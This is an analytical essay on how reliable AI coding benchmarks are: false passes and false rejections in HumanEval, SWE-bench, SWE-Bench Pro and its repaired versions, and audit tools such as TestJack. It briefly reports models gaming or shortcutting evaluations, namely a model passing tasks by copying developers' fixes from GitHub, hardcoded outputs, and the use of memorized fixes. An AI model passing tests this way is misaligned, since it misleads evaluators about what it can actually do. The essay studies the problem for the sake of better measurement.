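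*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask about details missing from a problem. Two PhD students took 419 contest problems and deleted one to three details from each, such as a rule for breaking ties. For each deletion, they wrote a question that would recover the missing detail. A model had up to six rounds, and in each it could ask one question or submit its program. If its question matched one the students had written, it received the deleted detail. Otherwise, it was told that there was no ambiguity on that point. Hidden tests then graded the program.

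| Model | Passed with the full statement | Passed with details deleted and questions allowed | Questions asked per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 41.1% | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 1.26 |

The models scored higher when they could ask questions than when they had only the shortened statement, but none matched its score with the full statement. Recovering every deleted detail would have taken 1.65 questions per problem on average, and most models asked fewer. When a problem had two missing details, even the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. Three of the models always asked about a missing rule for rounding or precision, but no model asked about missing rules for comparisons and ties more than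 12.5% of the time.

Fang and colleagues conclude that models ask too few questions, which is probably true, but the number of questions is a poor measure of the harm done by the deletions. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked five times as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lost about as many points. Some deletions left the model with nothing it needed to ask. In one example, a stack starts with 100 cards and the program handles at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes one card. The students deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack never runs out, but this follows from the numbers. The model failed because it started with an empty stack, contrary to the remaining text. In another problem, the students deleted a worked example, but the statement still asked for the shortest palindrome, and the model printed a longer one. These reading mistakes suggest that models benefit when a contest statement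 repeats a point.

The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. Some of the tested models may also have been trained on the original problems and memorized the missing details, which would make them look better at handling vague requests than they are.

### If a person would get credit, should the AI?

Davis's comment on AlphaCode was about the examples, but people also disagree about what passing the hidden tests shows. When a student passes them, people say the student has solved the problem. ICPC's *Judging Notes* for the 2026 World Finals tell teams that "Accepted" means their submission was correct. Kattis' *How judging is done* is more cautious, saying that an accepted program solved the problem "as far as we could tell". Both verdicts depend on what the program does, not on how the contestant came up with it, so it would be odd to call the problem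 unsolved if a language model had written the same program.

The same parity argument applies to the complaint that tests are finite. People's accepted programs are sometimes wrong too, so the complaint isn't specific to AI. Hort and Moonen cite a study of 939 AtCoder problems, which found that 43.1% of the problems had wrong programs among the accepted ones.

The argument is right that a program's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But people can't observe correctness directly, only whether the program passes its tests, and a pass can be stronger evidence of correctness for one author than for another.

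One possible difference is the number of attempts. Suppose a wrong program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the hidden tests. Somebody who submits one wrong program will almost never get undeserved credit, but a system that submits 1,000 independent ones has a 63% chance of it. With AlphaCode's limit of ten submissions, the chance is about 1%, however many programs the system wrote and discarded beforehand. The objection is therefore about the rules of the contest, and it has little force against Ultra-CC, which had the same submission limits as the students it beat.

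A model may also have trained on the problem and its solutions. Rosa and Gonzalez-Barahona think this is possible for two of their three models, which were trained after the problems had appeared. Problems from a live contest, as in the 2026 results for Ultra-CC and OpenAI's system, avoid this difficulty, but a new problem may still resemble an old one. The Polish jury rejects tasks that a contestant could solve by applying a textbook method directly, because it wants to test creativity instead of knowledge. Finding a problem that is unfamiliar in this sense is much harder for a model that has trained on most of the published ones. A familiar problem is a weaker test of the model's creativity, but the program it wrote may still be correct.

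Models may fail in ways that problem setters did not foresee. The Polish jury writes the wrong solutions that it can imagine pupils producing, so its tests may be weak against mistakes that pupils don't make. Rivals might find such mistakes by hacking, but AlphaCode's entries were not open to hacks. If models do make unusual mistakes, a pass is weaker evidence for a model's program than for a student's, even with identical tests. Hort and Moonen expect human hacks to help in evaluating models trained on human code, which is reasonable if such models make human mistakes. One could check whether they do by collecting wrong programs from models and from people and seeing whether the same tests catch both.

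People also treat a pass as evidence about the programmer. An employer who hires a contest winner to write the turnstile software will expect the winner to think of the school groups, or at least to ask how people pay. The contest didn't test for that, but the employer knows what people who can program are usually like. There is less reason to assume that the same abilities go together in a model, so evaluators have to test directly how it handles incomplete requests.

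## How often does a wrong program pass the tests?

Researchers count false passes by rechecking passing programs more strictly, either by reading them or by running more tests. Their estimates range from about 1% of passes to more than 60%. They vary this much partly because some researchers searched harder for faults, and partly because wrong programs are much more common on some tasks.

Li and colleagues made an early estimate while building AlphaCode. For each of several datasets, they picked 50 problems that a small version of their model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. On APPS, 60% of these programs were wrong, and on HumanEval 30%. Their own collection of contest problems started out no better, at 62%, partly because Codeforces doesn't show its longest tests in full. They made more tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number or swapping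 characters, and kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. With about 204 tests per problem instead of 12, the share of wrong programs fell to 4%. (Another 42% gave right answers but were too slow for the contest.)

Fifty programs is a small sample, so a result of 30% is compatible with a true figure from about 19% to 44%. The model also had up to a million attempts at each contest problem, compared with 200 at each HumanEval problem, which gave wrong programs many more chances to pass the tests.

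Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, enlarged HumanEval's tests about 80-fold with a system called EvalPlus. They gave ChatGPT each reference solution and used it to generate about 30 difficult inputs. EvalPlus then altered these, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about a thousand more. To pass, a program had to give the same output as the reference solution on every input. For about half of the problems, the researchers also specified the valid inputs, so that no program would fail on an input the problem wasn't meant to cover.

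One program that EvalPlus caught was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program had passed all the original tests, even though it sorted the elements and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't keep its elements in order.

When EvalPlus enlarged HumanEval's tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its programs that had passed were wrong. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, a model that anyone could download, fell only from 71.3% to 67.1% and overtook ChatGPT. EvalPlus later enlarged MBPP's tests too.

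Liu and colleagues also looked for a small set of tests that would work nearly as well as the full set. When they chose tests that together ran every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. Tests that had caught wrong programs by other models also caught more of GPT-4's, lowering its score to 78.7%, close to the result with the full set.

### Patches to real projects

Most later studies use SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The AI system receives a project's code and an issue (a bug report or feature request) and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The tests come from the developers who originally dealt with the issue, and their fix serves as the reference solution. A subset called SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that professional developers checked for unclear issues and unfair tests.

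In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 passing patches by an agent built on GPT-4 and compared them with the developers' fixes, without adding tests. They judged 78 of the patches (31%) to be wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place. Nine of the 78 were included because they changed different files or functions from the developers' fix, which is weak evidence that a patch is wrong, since programmers can often fix a bug in more than one place.

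The same paper reports that the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%, but weak tests account for less than half of that fall. The lower score also excludes 82 patches for issues where somebody had already written the solution, and 35 patches that couldn't be confirmed from the logs to have passed every test. Removing only the 78 patches attributed to weak tests from the 251 would lower the score from 10.9% to 7.5%.

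Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a model write new tests and examined each case where an agent's patch and the developers' fix gave different results. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data in x and y. The original test removed values from both at once, so it missed a patch that stopped with an error when only x had gaps. The researchers found 345 wrong patches that had been recorded as passes in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. They found some of these by fixing the program that reads the test logs, which had misread results spanning more than one line.

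Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, started with an easier check. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests on passing patches by three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

They then built PatchDiff, which uses a model to look for a test that gives different results for the agent's patch and the developers' fix. It found one for 29.6% of the patches. In a clear case from the mathematics library SymPy, a certain mode gave users an error about imaginary coordinates when they had entered none. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

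But a patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong and four were correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51. Counting only the certain cases, they estimate that about 11% of all passes were false. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 30%.

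Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a model write subtly wrong versions of the developers' fixes that still passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) by the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, or about 1%.

However, a higher count isn't necessarily better. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the developers' fix, and the researchers had to correct those tests by hand. Excluding those tasks, 15.2% of the patches failed the new tests.

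Some doubtful tests may remain. One issue was a request for the web framework Django to pass a database password through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. 25 patches that don't make the conversion fail a new test that uses a non-text password. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so whether these patches are wrong depends on whether a programmer should handle them without being told to.

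### Where should the new tests come from?

A model that writes tests from the task statement alone may get an expected answer wrong, such as 1 for the median of [3,1,2], and correct programs then fail. Taking the expected answers from a reference solution avoids such mistakes, but it makes every choice in that solution a requirement, such as returning 1.5 as the median of [1,2].

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the requirements from the statement and checks the expected answers against the reference solution. This check removes the mistaken test on [3,1,2], because the reference solution fails it. It doesn't remove the test on [1,2], so the system also has a second model look for tests that require more than the statement does.

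The check works only if the reference does everything the problem statement requires. Liu and colleagues found 18 faulty reference solutions in the original HumanEval, including one that rejected the valid date 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. If TestJack used that reference, it would discard a correct test on that date, and a submission with the same fault would still pass.

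### How TestJack examines a submission

TestJack examines each passing submission separately. An agent running on GPT-5.5 sets up three copies of the project: one with the submission, one with the reference solution, and one unchanged. The unchanged copy shows which of the benchmark's tests already pass without a solution, and those tests are no evidence that the submission succeeded.

The agent then divides the task statement into requirements and notes which of them the benchmark's tests cover. It looks for code in the submission that those tests never run, and for signs of test gaming such as stored answers. It may also make small changes to the code and see which ones don't cause any test to fail. For each fault it suspects, it writes a test that must fail on the submission and pass on the reference.

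A second agent reviews these tests, with instructions not to infer any requirement from the reference solution. For example, it rejects a test that requires an exact error message when neither the statement nor the project's established public behaviour specifies the wording. If it accepts at least one test, TestJack counts the submission as refuted.

Requirements that the statement only implies are harder to judge. If more than half of the models ignore one in most of their passing submissions, TestJack treats the statement as unclear and doesn't refute any submission for it. For example, one task introduced a setting that records whether a text window is "following the end" of its contents, but didn't define it for windows with automatic scrolling turned off. All 30 submissions that Yao and colleagues examined handled that case the same way, but differently from the reference solution.

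Many refutations don't require such fine judgement. A task from the music server Navidrome explicitly required a new database column to record the image files that belong to each album. The benchmark graded submissions with a single test, which checked that the software found a file called "cover.jpg" in a folder. A submission by GPT-5.6 passed because it found the file, but it never created the column, so it had nowhere to store what it found. Navidrome's own older tests fail on this submission, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

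In another case, a function for the book catalogue Open Library had to report how many notes it had failed to move from one record to another. GPT-5.6 wrote code that reported 1 whenever there was a conflict, and it passed because the benchmark's test contained exactly one conflicting note. Yao and colleagues don't claim that this was deliberate, since the problem statement gave an example with "one failure".

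### One pass in three

Yao and colleagues collected 8,862 submissions by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks. Of these, 4,487 had passed, but TestJack refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of the passing submissions. Counting these as failures lowers the overall solve rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Submissions | Passed | Refuted | Share of passes refuted | Solve rate before and after |
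|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7%, 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4%, 16.5% |

The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refutations. On the other four benchmarks together, TestJack refuted 18.6% of passes. DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks and tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that benchmarks inherit from existing projects. Yao and colleagues conclude from DeepSWE's high refutation rate that careful test design doesn't solve the problem.

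They also ran SWE-ABS on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, where it refuted 248 passing submissions, compared with TestJack's 1,265. SWE-ABS writes its tests before examining any submission, so it can miss mistakes that are hard to predict. In one DeepSWE task, agents had to write a store for web cookies, including cookies marked "Secure", which the software may send only over HTTPS. One submission dropped the Secure mark when it copied cookies from another store. The benchmark's tests copied an ordinary cookie and checked a Secure cookie that had been added another way, so the submission passed even though the two features failed together.

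### How far to trust the refutations

Every refutation comes with a test that anybody can rerun, which is an advantage over a model's opinion of the code. But rerunning the test shows only that the submission fails it, not that the problem statement requires the behaviour being tested. Models made that judgement, and they may be wrong. A submission may also rest on a misreading of the statement that the examining model shares, in which case the model will find no fault. This is a particular worry when GPT-5.5 examines its own submissions.

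Another submission for the cookie task sent Secure cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections as well as HTTPS. TestJack's test enforces the task statement as written, but web browsers also send Secure cookies over both, and a maintainer might prefer that behavior.

A cheaper version of TestJack often reached different verdicts from the full audit. It audits up to three submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, it cost 15.4% as much as the full audit and caught 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had refuted. But it refuted 1,863 in total, and the full audit agreed with only about half of them. Yao and colleagues blame the disagreement mainly on unclear task statements, which they found in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. Some of the extra refutations may also reflect real faults that the full audit missed, because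 it looked for faults in each submission separately. The count of 1,545 could therefore be too high or too low.

The studies also disagree about SWE-bench Verified. TestJack refuted 7.6% of passes, PatchDiff led to an estimate of about 11%, and SWE-ABS rejected 19.8%. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the studies examined different agents' patches. The SWE-ABS figure is probably the highest partly because SWE-ABS takes its expected answers from the reference solution.

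### From the pass rate to the solve rate

A benchmark's score is also affected by correct programs that fail. Let p be the true solve rate, which is the share of submissions that are correct. Let a be the share of wrong submissions that pass, and b the share of correct submissions that fail. The correct submissions that pass make up p(1 − b) of the total, and the wrong ones that pass make up (1 − p)a. So:

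observed pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a and b are known, one can work back to the true solve rate:

p = (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Most of these studies report the share of passes that are wrong, rather than the false-pass rate a. That share depends on how hard the tasks are as well as on the tests. Suppose the tests let through 25% of wrong programs and never reject a correct one. If 90% of the programs are correct, 2.7% of the passes are wrong. If only 10% are correct, 69% of the passes are wrong, even with the same tests.

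If all of TestJack's verdicts are right and the benchmarks never reject a correct submission, the wrong submissions are the 4,375 that failed and the 1,545 that passed but that TestJack refuted. Then a, the share of wrong submissions that pass, is 1,545 out of 5,920, or 26%. The same calculation gives 27% for DeepSWE, 25% for SkillsBench, 24% for both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, and 23% for SWE-Marathon.

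The tests in all five benchmarks therefore passed nearly the same share of wrong submissions, even though the share of passing submissions shown to be wrong ranges from 7.6% to 53.6%. SWE-bench Verified looks much better than DeepSWE mainly because it received a far smaller share of wrong submissions. DeepSWE's tests weren't unusually weak, but they also weren't noticeably stronger than the inherited ones, which still gives some support to Yao and colleagues' conclusion about careful test design.

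### How two models can change places

False passes matter less for comparing models if they raise every score without changing the order. If a and b are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, the observed pass rate rises with p, so the order stays the same. The order can change when a or b differs between models.

Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks, and the tests reject 10% of the correct programs from either model.

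| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that are correct | 60 | 50 |
| Correct programs that pass | 54 | 45 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 4 | 20 |
| Score | 58 | 65 |

Model B scores seven points higher than Model A although it solved ten fewer tasks. This could happen if Model B's wrong programs usually handle the ordinary case and fail only on unusual ones, while Model A's wrong programs tend to fail on both. A benchmark that tests only the ordinary case would catch most of A's mistakes and miss many of B's.

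The top two agents on SWE-bench Verified scored 78.8% and 77.4%. On the stricter SWE-ABS tests, the first agent dropped to fifth place with 62.2%, and the second moved up to first with 65.4%. If the SWE-ABS tests are right and the original tests rejected no correct patches, the original tests passed 44% of the first agent's wrong patches and 35% of the second's.

Applying one average value of a to every model therefore cannot correct a ranking. Each model needs its own measurement, including new models, which may make different mistakes.

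TestJack examines only submissions that passed, so it doesn't measure b and can lower a model's score but not raise it. Its figure of 33.2% is the share of submissions that were both correct and accepted, or p(1 − b), so the true solve rate, p, is 33.2% divided by 1 − b. If the benchmarks reject 10% of correct submissions, the true rate is 36.9%. If they reject 34.4%, it is 50.6%, the same as the original score, because the two kinds of error cancel out. That would be a very high rate of false rejection, but the rate is unlikely to be zero. OpenAI had developers screen SWE-bench partly because some of its tests were so specific that they could reject correct solutions.

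## What happens when a benchmark takes its tests from a project's own developers?

A large open-source project keeps a public record of thousands of finished tasks, many with a description, an accepted solution and tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) turned such records into a benchmark without writing any new tests. This made realistic tasks easy to collect, but many of the tests reject correct programs.

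SWE-bench started with about 90,000 pull requests from popular Python projects. A pull request is a change that a programmer submits for a project's maintainers to accept. The researchers kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each one, they added the new tests to the old code and ran them, then added the rest of the change and ran them again. A pull request became a task only if the software installed and ran properly and at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. This left 2,294 tasks.

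The AI system doesn't see the tests. Its patch must pass the tests that failed before the developers' fix, without breaking those that already passed. The first group checks whether the patch solves the problem, and in about 60% of the tasks it is a single test. The second group checks whether existing features still work, and it has a median of 51 tests.

Using the developers' own tests often works well. One issue from Sphinx, a documentation generator, concerned a heading that came out wrong when a certain setting was on. A model's patch made Sphinx behave as if the setting were always on. One of the project's tests turns the setting off, so the patch failed, as it should have.

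### Why correct patches fail

Running the tests before and after the developers' fix confirms that this fix passes, but the procedure doesn't check whether a different correct fix would pass. Jimenez and colleagues saw models' freedom to solve a problem in their own way as an advantage of SWE-bench, but tests that developers write alongside one solution sometimes fit only that solution.

Developers can reasonably write a test that calls a new function by the name they gave it. The test becomes a problem when a benchmark uses it to grade a patch by someone who may not know that name. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, similarly explains that developers write these tests to check a specific change, often after a long discussion, and that the issue may leave out what they agreed.

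OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. Making the setting work would be a reasonable fix, but the developers decided to retire it, and their test requires a warning in the exact words they settled on while discussing the pull request. To pass, a model's code would have to retire the setting too and happen to use the same words in its warning.

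OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two more cases. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the test file imports a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions. A patch that does the same work under another name fails at the import, before any test checks its behavior. In a task from SymPy, the developers fixed three issues in one pull request. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

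### Screening 1,699 tasks

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3. The developers objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks and to the issue in 38.3%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in all, including some with other faults, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

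An objection from any one of the three reviewers was enough to reject a task, so 61.1% is higher than the share a typical reviewer would have rejected. If each reviewer had independently objected to 27% of the tasks, about 61% of the tasks would have received at least one objection. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too strict.

GPT-4o's score more than doubled, from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the filter did more than remove hard tasks. But GPT-4o could pass some of the tasks it removed. If GPT-4o had failed them all, it would have scored only about 10.5% on the full benchmark, so it must have passed roughly 8% of them to reach 16%.

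The filter also made the benchmark less like ordinary programming work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the filter selects clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution, and that most programmers' tasks are not like that.

### Two estimates for the same 500 tasks

Brand and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was still flawed. They found 85 tasks, or 17% of the set, that none of the leaderboard's five best submissions had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all 85 is invalid, invalid tasks make up about 6% of the benchmark. If that share also holds for tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved, the total rises to 10%.

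In February 2026, OpenAI reported flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it had audited, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. This figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because tests that reject correct patches should be more common among tasks that a strong model fails. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found that 35.5% of the tasks had tests that enforced details of the developers' code, as in the Pylint case, 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the issue didn't mention, as in the SymPy case, and 5.1% had other faults.

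The two estimates still conflict after accounting for how the tasks were selected. If OpenAI's reviewers were right about 59.4% of the 138 tasks, then 82 tasks are flawed, which is at least 16.4% of the 500. The overall share is probably far below 59%, though. Brand and Denain don't seem to have been more lenient. For example, they counted a task as invalid because its issue mentioned only negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. But their sample was small, and OpenAI had many more reviewers per task.

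The audit was also unlikely to find weak tests. If a task's tests accepted almost anything, o3 would have passed it consistently, so the task would not have been among the 138.

A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so models had little room left to improve without passing flawed tasks. But some models could pass tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled while working that Django had added it in about version 4.1. A programmer who wrote a correct patch from the issue alone would probably have failed the tests. Passing a task like this is better evidence of a model's memory than of its ability to fix bugs.

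OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### Writing the requirements to fit the tests

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) had tried to prevent false rejections. Its tasks come from larger changes to actively maintained projects, where the developers' fixes average 107 lines across four files. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based partly on the tests. If a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements quote it. If the tests call new functions, the task also names them. For example, one task asks for Google Books to be added as a data source for Open Library, and its requirements name the function that must fetch the data.

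Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions. That probably explains much of it, but the requirements also specify what to build. In the Open Library task, they specify when the program should consult Google Books and which fields it should save. Without them, a model may write a correct program that fails the tests, or simply a worse program.

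The additions make the grading fairer, but they reverse the usual order of specification and test, because somebody reads the tests and then writes their requirements into the specification. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark then measures how well a model follows detailed instructions rather than how well it resolves ambiguity.

The additions also left many grading errors. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on 30 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, and had a language model judge the patches. It found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. These figures come from a small sample and an interested party. Datacurve also reported that DeepSWE's tests accepted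 wrong patches only 0.3% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with TestJack refuting 43.5% of DeepSWE passes.

### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

By July 2026, the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI published an audit of those tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 for review. AI agents that could run each project's code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

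A model can pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but if 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 passes must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks were too easy, and the engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 passes came from tasks with tests that were too strict or descriptions that were vague or misleading. The model may have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered the developers' fix.

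Outsiders can't easily check the audit because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes the unstated requirements in the tests and a separate score for the cleaner tasks. That seems right, particularly since OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted only five months.

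### Repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89

Two groups then tried to repair SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro Verified revises 102 tasks that earlier audits or users had reported as faulty, and checks the revisions by running models on them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 731 public tasks. It was released in October and comes partly from Scale AI, the company behind the original.

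After two rounds of repairs, Dan and colleagues used AI agents to look for faults in two ways. One agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and the developers' fix. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two setups, and had a language model judge whether the AI system or the task caused each failure. Together, the searches flagged 200 tasks. A team of 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which reported faults were real, and a final review covered the whole set.

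The researchers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, for a total of 480 (66%). They counted each task once, under its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something that the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instructions give away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
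| The grading program or the computer setup is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 66% is far higher than OpenAI's 30%, but more than half of those 480 tasks had faults in the grading program or the setup. Many of the repairs to these faults only stopped the program from running unrelated tests. The faults that OpenAI looked for correspond roughly to unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests. These account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, close to the 27.4% that OpenAI's agents found.

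Grading faults can still reject good work. In one task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, a correct patch had to update a sample configuration file. The hidden tests came with their own change to that file, and the old grading program couldn't combine the two changes, so it failed the patch. Conflicts like this caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. None of their runs failed this way after the repair.

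The most common fault in the tasks themselves was an unstated requirement. One task was to make the security scanner Vuls list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application in a folder called "Sample.app" whose name the scanner can't read, and it passes only if the scanner reports "Sample". The developers' code removes the ".app", but the instructions omitted this rule and required agents to preserve names exactly, apart from spaces at the ends. Some agents sensibly reported "Sample.app" and failed. No run passed before Dan and colleagues added the missing rule. All five systems they tried afterwards solved the task.

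This is like adding "average the two middle numbers" to the median problem. "Sample" isn't more correct than "Sample.app", but the test is fair once the instructions specify "Sample". Likewise, the engineers required the instructions to state any behaviour that the developers' fix adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the developers coded it. They never changed a test to match the instructions, or the instructions to match a test that was wrong. In one discarded task, the instructions said that a function takes one type of object, but the test passed it another.

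### A second engineer starts from the text

An author who has seen the developers' fix can easily believe the instructions are complete, and running that fix on the tests won't reveal missing details.

Dan and colleagues therefore gave the revised instructions to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix. The engineer wrote a solution from these instructions, and the researchers kept the revision only if the solution passed the hidden tests. This check resembles the Polish olympiad jury's practice of writing a second solution.

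If someone had done this for the original Vuls task, they might well have reported "Sample.app" and exposed the fault. But one successful attempt shows only that one competent reader interpreted the text the way the tests require. If the tests rejected 30% of correct solutions, a single correct attempt would still pass 70% of the time. Several engineers working separately would be a better check, at several times the cost. The method also can't detect weak tests, because a correct solution passes those too.

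### What does 99.4% say about the earlier failures?

Claude Opus 5 passed 638 of the 642 remaining tasks, or 99.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest-scoring of the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested, passed 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

This suggests that flaws in the benchmark caused most of the strongest models' recent failures. The best evidence is a comparison of the same tasks before and after repair. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system they tested before the repair failed 18 of these tasks, and all the leading systems solved 15 afterward. The improvement is hard to attribute to newer models, since Claude Opus 5 was tested both before and after.

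The failures of 2025 need a different explanation. In one of Deng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 failed 541 tasks, but in 394 of these it never submitted a patch, so overly strict tests can't have caused those failures. The experiment limited each attempt to 50 steps and two dollars, and GPT-5's score rose from 25.9% to 41.8% when the researchers removed the cost limit. As models improved, they failed less often for other reasons, and faulty tasks made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

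Some of the rise to 99.4% also comes from how the researchers looked for faults. They examined failures by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 and repaired or discarded the tasks they found unfair, but they didn't examine passes in the same way. This procedure tends to raise scores, especially for the models whose failures it uses, whereas TestJack's procedure can only lower them. The audit probably didn't help Claude Opus 5 much compared with its rivals, since a missing requirement is unfair to every model, but repeating it with other models' failures would be useful.

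A model can also pass by copying the solution. In one of the earlier rounds, a model passed 351 tasks after copying the developers' fix from GitHub, but it passed only 237 of them when the researchers blocked the site. Dan and colleagues found a similar result on SWE-Bench Pro Verified, where blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. V2 cuts agents off from the internet while they work, but the developers' fixes were public before the models were trained, so some of the 638 passes may still come from memorized fixes.

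### The weak tests

The engineers found 34 tasks whose tests were too weak. They discarded 33, added a check to the other, and wrote no other new tests. One of the 34 tasks was to give Flipt a new cache, which stores data so that the program can fetch it again quickly. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

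Discarding these tasks removes the known false passes but doesn't strengthen the remaining tests, some of which are probably weak too. OpenAI's engineers had found about twice as many weak tests in the original benchmark, and the agent that looked for them in V2 read the tests without running any code. Dan and colleagues also checked that an empty patch fails every task, but that only rules out tests that pass when the code hasn't changed.

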